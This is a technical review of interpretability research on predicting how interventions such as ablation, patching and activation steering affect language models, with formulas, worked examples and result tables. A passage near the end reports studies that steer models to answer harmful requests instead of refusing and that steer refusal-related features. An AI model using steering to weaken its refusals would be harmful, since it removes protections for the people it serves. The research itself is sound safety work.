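| Reader's weights | Overlap with d | Change at strength 2 | Change at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the second reader outputs nothing until its input reaches a threshold, and on this prompt its input starts 1.5 below that threshold. At strength 2, the input rises by 1.2 and the reader still outputs nothing. At strength 3, the input rises by 1.8 and the reader outputs 0.3. On another prompt, where the input starts only 1 below the threshold, strength 2 is enough to produce an output. The effect depends on the prompt and the strength, even though the connections are the same in all three cases.

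The third reader's input can also change, even though its overlap with d is zero. If the first reader is in an earlier layer and adds 0.5 along (0, 1) for each unit of input it gains, the third reader's input rises by 1 at strength 2. The overlap with d measures only the direct route, while the full gradient also includes routes through other components.

### Reading connections from the weights

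Elhage and colleagues introduced a score in 2021 for how strongly one attention head reads what another writes. Outside toy models, researchers found the results hard to interpret, according to *Talking Heads* (2024). Wang extended the score to every pair of components in a model:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the matrix through which the first component writes, R is the matrix through which the second reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the first neuron's write direction and the second's read direction, so C can be high whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second.

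The calculation needs no text. It took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, on one consumer graphics card. Wang found 140,927 pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small with a C of 0.2 or more, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The activity of the most tightly coupled pairs, those with a C of at least 0.5, has a median correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

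To test the map, Wang used a standard algorithm to group GPT-2's 144 attention heads into communities. One community of thirty contained all five known induction heads, which let the model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Freezing the output of all thirty heads at its average reduced the model's ability to copy random text by 94.7%, compared with 60.8% for the five known heads alone and typically 1.9% for random groups of thirty. Grouping heads by their weights therefore found others that matter for copying and that tests of single heads had missed. But the map shows only which heads belong together, not what they do, and Wang chose this community because its function was already known.

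A second experiment came closer to a forecast of side effects. Wang started with ten directions that heads throughout the model share and picked the two that overlapped most with information about position and least with word content, aiming to stop copying and spare other abilities. Deleting the two directions removed 82 to 96% of the copying ability in six models. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by between 1.3 and 9.7 nats per token, whereas deleting two random directions raised it by at most 0.2. A rise of one nat means that the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7, on a geometric average. For Pythia-6.9B the rise was 8.6 nats, a factor of about 5,400.

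In the three GPT-2 models, this collateral damage was less than half of what Wang caused by deleting the two main directions of the model's activity, but in the three Pythia models it was greater. Low overlap with word content in the weights therefore did not guarantee that a direction could be deleted without harm. Wang describes the map as one of potential connectivity because it shows which channels the weights allow, but not which ones the model uses on a given text.

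### Feature overlap and interference weights

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, researchers also measure links between features. Each feature s in a trained dictionary has a direction d_s that it writes, and each feature t has a direction e_t that it reads. The link between them is

V = d_s · e_t

which Anthropic's researchers call a virtual weight. Each one costs a single dot product, but someone must train the dictionary first. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, estimated that the kind they use would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

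Many of these links serve no useful function and exist only because superposition makes feature directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such links "interference weights". Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of them even among the strongest one in a million positive links, many of which joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

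Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear cases of large but unhelpful weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN", but its largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that link affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, though other links usually outweigh it. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so size alone was a poor guide to whether a weight helped. Most weights had hardly any effect on the output, and removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

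One remedy is to weight each link by how often its two features are active together in a large body of text. Co-activation alone is only functional connectivity, so Ameisen and colleagues multiply it by the virtual weight:

T = V × mean(a_s a_t) / mean(a_t)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the two features, and the means are taken over the whole text. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) ranks links with a similar product. Computing the means requires running the model over a corpus, and Turner and colleagues used 537 million tokens for a related calculation. But most of the links that make no sense to a human reader then rank lower.

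The correction introduces its own errors. If feature s suppresses feature t so strongly that the two are never active together, T is zero. Ameisen and colleagues also found that some tiny virtual weights get high scores only because their features are often active together.

T can also miss side effects because its averages come from ordinary text, while steering can activate a feature where it would normally be inactive. If a researcher pushed hard along the direction that "IN" writes, the support for "utions" would grow with the push, and the links that normally outweigh it might no longer do so. A map without interference weights would omit the link from "IN" to "utions", so it could describe the model's normal behaviour well and still miss the effect of an unusual intervention.

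Direction alone can also suggest an effect that does not occur. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested learned features in toy models whose true features are known. It notes that a learned feature's direction can match a true feature even if the learned feature never activates when it should. In one check, the match was strong but reversed in sign (−0.82). Steering the wrong way along the learned direction had a measured effect of exactly zero, because a threshold at the output cut off all negative values.

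### Gradient estimates

The measures described so far do not depend on the prompt. To find which components matter for a particular prompt, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a swapped name, then copy one component's activation from one run into the other and record how the output changes. This is a true intervention, but it needs a separate run for every component.

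Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate,

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

where M is a score for the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and δ is the difference in the component's activation between the two inputs. This is the first-order forecast again, with the model's output as the reader. A single backward pass, the calculation that also drives training, yields the gradient for every component at once.

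The estimate assumes the rest of the network responds linearly, which can fail, as it does for the neuron that starts 1.5 below its threshold. Steering at strength 3 raises this neuron's input by 1.8, so its true output is 0.3. The gradient before the push is zero, which gives a forecast of zero at any strength, and the gradient after the push is one, which gives a forecast of 1.8. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) warns for this reason that a gradient taken at one steering strength may misstate the effect over the full range. Averaging the gradient over the whole push gives the right answer, because the gradient is zero for the first five sixths of the push and one for the rest, and 1.8 × 1/6 = 0.3, but it takes many more backward passes.

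For smooth networks, the leading error is a second-order term:

Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with real patching in 14 combinations of model and task. Across these combinations, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects varied from 7% to 69% of the range of the true effects. They then added the second-order term, either once or in five smaller steps along the path.

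| Model and task | Plain estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". The corrections worked well on this task, except that a single large step overshot in Pythia-410M. They hardly helped with factual recall, where the error was still at least 32% in every model after five steps.

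The errors came mainly from how later layers responded, not from the component under study. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that mattered (r = 0.04), and a correction based on the activation function's curvature made the estimates much worse. Researchers therefore can't judge a forecast's reliability from the intervention site alone.

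The estimated and true rankings agreed only moderately, with Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, ranging from 0.35 to 0.72. In GPT-2, the attention head with the seventh-largest true effect ranked 27th in the estimates, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. To flag such cases, Zhang and Wang propose dividing the size of the second-order term by that of the first-order estimate. For this head the ratio was 1.32, far above their suggested limit of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, the same limit flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and nearly two thirds of those flags were false alarms.

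Gradient estimates of an intervention's effect can be accurate in one model and inaccurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with real patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089, no better than chance, in π0.5. Some real interventions are therefore necessary even when most effects are estimated from gradients. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses them to learn where the estimates are wrong, then corrects the estimates for other components on the same prompt or for the same component on other prompts.

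### Attribution graphs

A gradient estimate gives one number per component but does not show the path by which that component affects the output. Attribution graphs trace this path using transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output using a few active features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder replaces a step of the computation, so researchers can work out how one feature affects the next. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for half of the non-trivial prompts they tested.

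To study one prompt, they add the transcoder's remaining errors back in as constants. They also freeze two things at the values the model produced on that prompt, its attention weights and its rescaling factors. The links between features are then linear, and each has the value

A = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of the earlier feature and w_st adds up all the direct routes from s to t. For indirect routes, they drop the signs, rescale the links so that those entering each feature sum to 1, and add paths of every length:

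B = A + A² + A³ + …

If one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40% of a third's, the path through the second contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the first feature's influence on the third. The compute needed to build a graph grows with the number of active features on the prompt, since each needs its own backward pass.

An arithmetic example shows how such a graph can forecast which parts of a computation an intervention will spare. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the feature for a number ending in 6. The features on the last-digit path weakened, those for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. The new last digit, 8, is the last digit of 9 + 9, while the features for the size of the sum kept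 the first digit at 9. By the same logic, reversing the feature for the final 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91, so the graph was better at predicting which path the intervention would disrupt than the exact wrong answer.

For a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of the ablation. Influence also predicted the effects on the model's output better than two simpler baselines, the feature's activation and its direct link to the output.

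The correlation of 0.72 is encouraging, but the test was favourable. The researchers kept attention patterns frozen during the ablations too, which ruled out one of the main ways a real intervention's effects can spread. With attention frozen, direct links are fixed linear effects, so predictions about them were almost certain to hold, and only the indirect effects through further features were really tested. Both quantities also ignored sign, so the correlation concerns which features change most, not whether they rise or fall.

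A stricter test compared how a disturbance changed the whole state of the replacement model and of the original. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, and were much larger in the size of the change than in its direction. Forecasts from such a graph are therefore less reliable for distant side effects than for nearby ones.

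*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) intervened on the 40 strongest cross-layer links in each of 300 graphs, one per conversation. The direction of the effect matched the graph almost every time, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. The strongest links are also the easiest to get right, so this accuracy may not hold for weak ones. The correlation between a link's strength and the size of its effect fell as conversations grew from two turns to six, which the paper attributes to higher-order effects that accumulate over longer texts.

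*DifFRACT* (2026) used a less selective design in FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images. It ablated features in the original model and checked all 870 ordered pairs in a set of thirty, including those with weak links. But influence in the graph, unlike the measured effects, has no units, so this test too can only check whether the graph predicts which effects are larger, not how large they will be.

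None of this covers changes in attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calls its direct effects exact but notes that they exclude each feature's impact on attention patterns. If steering makes a head attend to a different word, the forecast omits every effect of that change.

### Measuring connections by intervening

Measuring effective connectivity directly takes one run per component for each prompt, which is feasible for GPT-2's 144 heads. Testing every pair of heads takes 10,296 runs per prompt, and testing every group of three takes nearly half a million.

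The groups matter because effects do not simply add up. For two sets of components X and Y,

effect(X and Y) = effect(X) + effect(Y) + interaction

and tests of one component at a time leave out the last term. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured it for the 2023 circuit of heads with which GPT-2 small solves the name task. The score was the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name. Ablating all the heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, but the interaction with the circuit was −2.52. As a result, ablating every head in the model did 1.08 less damage than ablating the circuit alone. Some of the outside heads must be harmful once the circuit is gone, and their individual scores would not have shown it.

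Testing one site at a time can still reveal something about such interactions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examined how clearly an experiment could distinguish rival hypotheses about how two heads interact. In 171 of 185 cases, the difference between the hypotheses was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when both heads changed together than when they changed one at a time.

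Redundancy causes a similar problem. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablated features in GPT-2 that each respond to a particular name. Removing one feature lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.67 logits on average and had essentially no effect on prompts about other names. Yet the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly after fifteen such features were removed at once. Someone who tried to remove a behaviour this way could correctly forecast the small side effects and still fail to remove the behaviour.

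### Self-repair

An ablation often does less damage than the component's own contribution would suggest, because later components partly compensate. In 2023, researchers tracing the name circuit in GPT-2 found "backup" heads that contributed more after they ablated the main ones. McGrath and colleagues reported the same pattern between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B that year and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to rescaling and part to a small number of neurons that oppose an earlier head. Rescaling can contribute because removing a large term from the residual stream makes the remaining terms relatively bigger. They concluded that this self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

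Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. Suppose an early neuron adds 3 to the score for the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever the early one adds. Normally the two contribute 3 − 1 = 2. Ablating the early neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The later neuron appears to have repaired a third of the damage, but on Ahmad and colleagues' account nothing switched on in response. They call a component like the later neuron a counterweight.

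An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish a counterweight from a component that switches on, since it tests only one point. The team therefore varied the dose. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false, and in each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The team set these core neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is their normal activity, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the activity for the opposite answer. A later component's contribution to the verdict then followed a straight line,

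E = own + γλ

with a negative γ for counterweights and a positive one for components that pass the signal on. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the effects at two doses in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Beyond λ = −1 the response levelled off. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the components they checked.

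The team could also predict the strength of these links from the weights. The overlap between what a core neuron writes and what a later component reads had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of γ. This is some of the best evidence that connectivity predicts an intervention's effects, but the overlap does not indicate whether a component opposes the signal or passes it on. It also correlated about as well with the components' normal contributions as with γ. The result comes from one task, and the team had selected the components because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth.

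If self-repair is linear within the normal range of activity, a forecast from the full gradient already accounts for it, because the gradient includes the paths through the components that compensate. A forecast from direct overlap alone would leave out the compensation and overstate the effect.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for backup components whose ablation has little effect in the intact model but much more after the main components are removed. The linear account can explain why such backups look dormant. A component with a linear response, own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 at the normal dose and 1 when the signal is absent. But three of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2's name circuit did not fit the linear account, so some repair may work differently.

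*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads (which fetch information from earlier text) from Pythia-410M, one after another. Backup heads then contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, apparently because they had less to offset. A further test removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads still responded, but the backup heads did not. The backup heads' response to the full removal must therefore have depended on indirect routes, which a map of direct write–read overlap does not include.

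Forecasting how much a network will compensate for a disturbance requires knowing more than the disturbance's size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with random changes of the same size in the same place, and found that the compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed. Two interventions of equal size can therefore leave quite different amounts of damage.

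## Can the side effects of steering a feature be predicted before steering it?

A developer who wants to steer a model can often choose among several features that look equally relevant. A useful forecast would rank them by how much else steering them would disturb. Duan (June 2026) ran the most direct test of such a forecast, using 300 SAE features in each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models and SAEs are all published, so others can repeat the test without training anything.

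### Measuring the side effects

Duan cut 2,048 passages of 48 tokens from Wikipedia articles and excluded features that were almost never or almost always active. Duan then tested each sampled feature on the 16 passages that activated it most strongly, 16 random ones, and 16 that activated it weakly or not at all. On each passage, Duan added the feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token, at a strength of 1, and compared the result with an unmodified run.

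The first outcome is how consistent the effect is across passages. If Δℓᵢ is the change in the logits on passage i and Δℓ̄ is the average change, the score is

S = mean of cos(Δℓᵢ, Δℓ̄)

A push scores 1 if it moves the logits in the same direction on every passage. If it moved them in unrelated directions on n passages, the score would be about 1/√n, or 0.14 for 48 passages. A variant of the score ignores the sign of each cosine.

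The second outcome, collateral, is the number of features that change by more than 0.05 in a second SAE, which reads the stream one to four layers further on. Duan counts these within a fixed panel of frequently active features (1,024 in Llama). Since steering with a large effect tends to change more features, a second version of the measure divides the count by the size of the change in the logits.

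### The predictors and the baselines

The predictors fall into four families, and none requires steering. The geometric predictors include the lengths of the feature's decoder direction (which it writes) and encoder direction (which it reads), the angle between the two, and crowding. Crowding is the average absolute cosine between the feature's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. It is similar to degree in a network, since a crowded feature overlaps strongly with many others.

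Activation statistics describe how often, how strongly and how evenly a feature fires across the passages. Co-activation statistics describe how many other features fire along with it, which makes them a form of functional connectivity. The last family is the feature's direct effect on output words,

r = d × W_U

where d is the decoder direction and W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. From r, Duan computes how large the effect is and whether it falls on a few words or spreads over many.

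These are rough substitutes for the gradient in the first-order forecast. Duan cites that formula as motivation but does not compute the gradient of each later feature, so the test omits the most specific connectivity information available in a transformer.

A ridge regression then forecasts each outcome from the predictors, with five-fold cross-validation. The main version leaves out activation strength, which serves as a baseline along with firing frequency. The table gives the rank correlation between the forecast and actual counts of disturbed features.

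| Model | Firing frequency | Activation strength | Geometry | Direct effect on words | All except activation strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.000 | 0.301 | 0.512 | 0.056 | 0.556 |
| Pythia-70M | −0.050 | 0.019 | 0.087 | 0.588 | 0.613 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.138 | 0.293 | 0.329 | −0.039 | 0.381 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.247 | 0.540 | 0.511 | 0.631 |

The full set beat both baselines in every model, though in Gemma it was only modestly better than activation strength alone. If the data are roughly normally distributed, these correlations mean that using the forecast to pick the more disruptive of two random features would be right about 63% of the time in Gemma and 72% in Llama, against 50% by chance. The correlations for forecasts of consistency were similar, at 0.554, 0.590, 0.396 and 0.447 in the order of the table.

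Co-activation alone predicted the count poorly, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.20 in the three smaller models. Geometry and the direct effect on words are both computed directly from the weights, and at least one of them predicted the count better in each of these models.

### Is the forecast only about the size of the effect?

A predictor could do well just by identifying which features have the largest effect when pushed. To test for this, Duan removed the part of the score explained by effect size, push strength and natural activation, then forecast what was left. The correlation stayed at 0.556 in GPT-2 and fell to 0.490 in Pythia, 0.366 in Llama and 0.237 in Gemma. For the variant that ignores signs, Gemma's correlation was 0.008.

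The same analysis shows that forecasts can rank features well by their side effects but predict the size of those effects poorly. In GPT-2 the corrected forecasts had an R² of 0.41, but in Gemma it was −0.17, worse than predicting the average for every feature. Adding activation strength to the GPT-2 predictors raised the rank correlation slightly, to 0.585, but lowered R² to −92. A few very large errors, presumably for features with extreme activations, could lower R² that much without changing the order of the other features.

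Duan did not apply this correction to the count of disturbed features, which matters most for Llama. In the other three dictionaries, all decoder directions have the same length, so a strength of 1 pushes every feature equally far. In Llama's, the lengths vary, and length alone had a rank correlation of 0.727 with the size of the effect on the logits. Part of the 0.631 correlation therefore reflects some features being pushed harder than others. The count per unit of effect is a fairer target, and the correlation with it was 0.474, still about twice that of activation strength (0.230).

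### Choosing cleaner features

For a screening test, Duan set aside some of the 300 features, trained the regression on the others and had it forecast a single cleanliness score,

Q = Z(consistency) − Z(log(1 + collateral per unit of effect))

where Z rescales each outcome to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The features with the highest forecasts formed a "clean" group and those with the lowest a "messy" one, after a filter that kept only features with middling forecasts of effect size. Duan then steered both groups on new passages. The GPT-2 forecasts used geometry only, and the others used everything except activation strength.

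| Model | Features per group | Consistency, clean and messy | Collateral per unit of effect, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 32 | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.682 and 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 0.174 and 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 0.220 and 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

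In GPT-2, both outcomes improved, although the gain on collateral (p = 0.020) is not significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests. In Pythia, only consistency improved, and the clean features also had larger effects on the logits than the messy ones, despite the filter. In Llama, the clean features disturbed about a quarter fewer later features per unit of effect than the messy ones, and the two groups had almost identical effect sizes. The Llama result is the study's best evidence that a forecast can reduce collateral in a fairly large model.

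Llama's consistency scores are low in both groups. Unrelated effects would score about 0.06 on 256 passages, so 0.22 indicates some agreement. But even the clean features pushed the output in quite different directions from one passage to the next.

Comparing the best and worst forecasts also makes the method look more useful than it is, because nobody would choose the worst features on purpose. A developer without a forecast would choose more or less at random, and Duan also tested random groups. In GPT-2, the clean features were more consistent than random ones, but their collateral was not significantly lower (3.49 against 3.83). In Gemma, the clean and random groups were nearly equal, at 0.433 and 0.434. The forecast there identified some features to avoid but none that were better than average.

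### A procedure that transfers and a predictor that does not

The best single predictor of side effects differed between models. In GPT-2 it was crowding, which had a rank correlation of 0.466 with the number of disturbed features. In Pythia and Llama it was the size of the direct effect on output words, which correlated with collateral effects at 0.391 and 0.464, respectively. In Gemma it was the length of the encoder direction, which correlated with consistency at 0.350.

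Crowding mattered most in models whose dictionaries were crowded. The average was 0.39 in GPT-2 and 0.37 in Pythia, compared with 0.26 in Llama and 0.18 in Gemma. Four models and three types of SAE are too few to tell whether this pattern comes from the model, the SAE or chance.

Duan therefore concludes that the method transfers but the mechanism does not. Measuring a sample of features, fitting a regression and ranking the rest worked to some degree everywhere, but the regression had to be refitted each time. Someone with a new model would first have to steer a few hundred of its features, and could then rank tens of thousands more without steering them. DBS risk maps similarly require outcomes from earlier patients, but steering a few hundred features is far easier than performing a few hundred operations.

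Changing the dictionary can alter the result. When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs with ones four times as wide and kept everything else the same, the regression still beat both baselines, but the screening test no longer showed a significant reduction in collateral (0.248 against 0.293, p = 0.09). With 25 features per group, the test could easily have been too small to confirm a real effect. A version that used only the direct effect on words now improved consistency instead.

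### A gentle push and an internal proxy

The pushes in this test were very small. In the screening groups for the three smaller models, the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering averaged 0.007 or less. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is 0 when they are identical. A user would rarely notice such a small change, but people who steer a model want a visible one. Forecasts that assume a roughly linear response should get worse as the push grows, and the only check at other strengths fits this expectation. In GPT-2, the clean group's advantage in collateral held at strengths of 0.5 and 1 but was no longer significant at 2, while its advantage in consistency held at all three.

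Duan also steered only one token position, whereas steering in practice usually continues through the whole text. The study measured side effects by counting changed SAE features, which may not correspond to anything a user would mind. Twenty small changes to punctuation features count for more than one change to a deception feature. The count also misses any rarely active features that steering activates, because the panel includes only frequently active ones. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, instead measured changes in 67 behaviours, and correctly forecast whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of the cases their method flagged.

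### Features that need less force

Several other studies forecast whether steering will succeed, which matters for side effects because people are tempted to steer harder when it fails. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours at a range of strengths. As the strength increased, the intended trait became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance to the question only declined. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when the same behaviour was requested in a prompt.

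*Look Before You Steer* tests whether a feature's geometry predicts how strongly it must be steered. For each of 75 to 300 features related to refusal, the researchers looked for the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate on a fixed set of requests by 10 percentage points. More crowded features tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and between −0.19 and −0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B. In one condition, crowding predicted the required strength better (−0.435) than a trial at low strength did (−0.339).

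The reason appears to be that features overlap. The neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with the general refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer, so they added to the effect. The relationship disappeared near the output of Gemma-2-2B, and in Qwen3-8B it did not hold among the features that responded. As with Gemma in Duan's study, the forecasts ranked features better than they predicted amounts, with a cross-validated R² of 0.07 at best.

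Crowding seems to lower the strength needed to steer a feature but also, in GPT-2, to raise the number of later features that a push of fixed strength disturbs. Suppose a crowded feature causes 1.5 times as much disturbance per unit of push as an isolated one, but needs a strength of 2 where the isolated feature needs 5. Its total disturbance would be 1.5 × 2 = 3, compared with 5 for the isolated feature, so the crowded feature would be the better choice even though it disturbs more at equal strength. Duan compared features at equal strength and *Look Before You Steer* leaves side effects to future work, so neither study settles which features have the fewest side effects at the strengths people would really use.

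### Conflicting results on separation

Researchers compute many steering vectors from example texts rather than taking them from an SAE. They average the model's activations on texts that show a behaviour, average them on texts that do not, and subtract. Bas and Novak found no relationship between the size of the gap between the two averages and the effectiveness of steering across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). With 50 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes a strong correlation but not a weak one.

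Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion with six models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared gap by the scatter within each group:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

Here μ is the difference between the two averages. This signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. How closely the difference within each pair of examples aligns with μ correlated with steerability nearly as well. This second measure ignores length, so long vectors alone cannot explain the result. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, had already found that this alignment predicts reliable steering across 36 datasets.

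The positive studies are more convincing than Bas and Novak's null result, at least for the outcome they measured. A gap between averages means little if the examples scatter widely, and in artificial data, where the true direction is known, the signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well μ recovered that direction (0.91). Bas and Novak also describe their predictor in two ways, first as a difference in activations and later as a difference in trait scores. But both positive studies used multiple-choice questions and measured how the logits of the answers shifted, while Bas and Novak had another model grade free-form answers, which is closer to how people use steering. Their null result may mean that separation predicts a shift in preference between two given answers better than it predicts the grade of a free-form answer.

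### Testing a feature's effect on outputs

A brief trial can replace some of the guesswork about what steering a feature will do. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that detect something in the input from features that change the output. One feature in an early layer of Gemma-2 responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it does nothing at moderate strengths and makes the model repeat "school" at high ones. A feature for hair in a later layer rarely matches the tokens that activate it, but amplifying it steers the model smoothly into writing about hair.

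They find the second kind by listing the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most promotes, amplifying the feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and checking whether those tokens become more likely. This measures effective connectivity, but under different conditions from those of the final use. The test takes a single run per feature, and even a low threshold eliminates about 60% of features.

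Arad and colleagues report that the filter makes steering with SAE features two to three times as effective on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. They got that figure by comparing their filtered features with scores published by the benchmark's creators. Their own unfiltered features scored higher than those published scores. Compared with the unfiltered features, the filter improved the score by a factor of about 1.9 in one layer (from 0.293 to 0.546) and 1.2 in another (from 0.387 to 0.470). *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise concludes that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it.

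The same trial could reveal some side effects. A few features score highly both as detectors and as drivers of output, and these tend to produce words that are only associated with the intended one. For example, steering a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare steering's success with its side effects. Its predictor applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer and measures how often the correct word already ranks first. Across 23 or 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia, this accuracy at the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering in five models. Much of this correlation comes from concepts that scored zero and could not be steered. Without the lowest-scoring concepts, the correlation was about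 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the other three.

Billa measured collateral as the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. The accuracy score correlated at 0.63 to 0.65 with the intended effect per unit of collateral. This does not show that the score forecasts harm, because the score already predicts the intended effect, which is the ratio's numerator. In Gemma-2-2B, the length of the steering vector had a rank correlation of 0.96 with collateral, so the strength of the push explained almost all the differences between concepts in harm on unrelated text. Duan used pushes of equal length in three of the four models, which rules out this explanation for those models.

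When side effects can't be predicted well enough before steering, a developer can try to predict them from the first few tokens of the steered answer. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1.4 million steered answers from three small models as under-steered, successful or over-steered (no longer a coherent answer to the prompt). Only 11 to 23% succeeded, depending on the model and method. A classifier predicted each answer's label by comparing the model's internal states with and without steering over at most the first six tokens. Its F1 score was about 0.7 (1 is perfect) on concepts it had not seen in training. The developer has to start steering to use this method, but can still stop or weaken the steering before the model finishes its answer.

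## Does overlap between two behaviours predict that changing one will change the other?

The side effects that users notice are changes in a model's behaviour rather than in its features. A developer who makes a model less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with users just to please them) wants to know whether it will also become colder, less honest or harder to correct. One way to predict this is to measure how much two behaviours overlap inside the model. If the same neurons contribute to both, or if their steering vectors have a high cosine (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), then changing one behaviour should change the other.

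### How far steering spills over

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards one of three goals: answering harmful requests instead of refusing them, hallucinating less, or showing less bias. They then looked for changes on 18 datasets covering nine areas, including social behaviour, moral and political judgement, and reasoning. They call the spillover entanglement and define it as

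E = √[(1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²]

where y and y′ are the scores on a dataset before and after steering, and the sum runs over the n datasets outside the target area. Squaring gives large changes extra weight. If steering moves one of four scores by 20 points and leaves the rest alone, E is 10 points. If it moves all four by 5 points, E is only 5. Improvements count as much as harms, so E measures how far a model drifts, not how much worse it gets.

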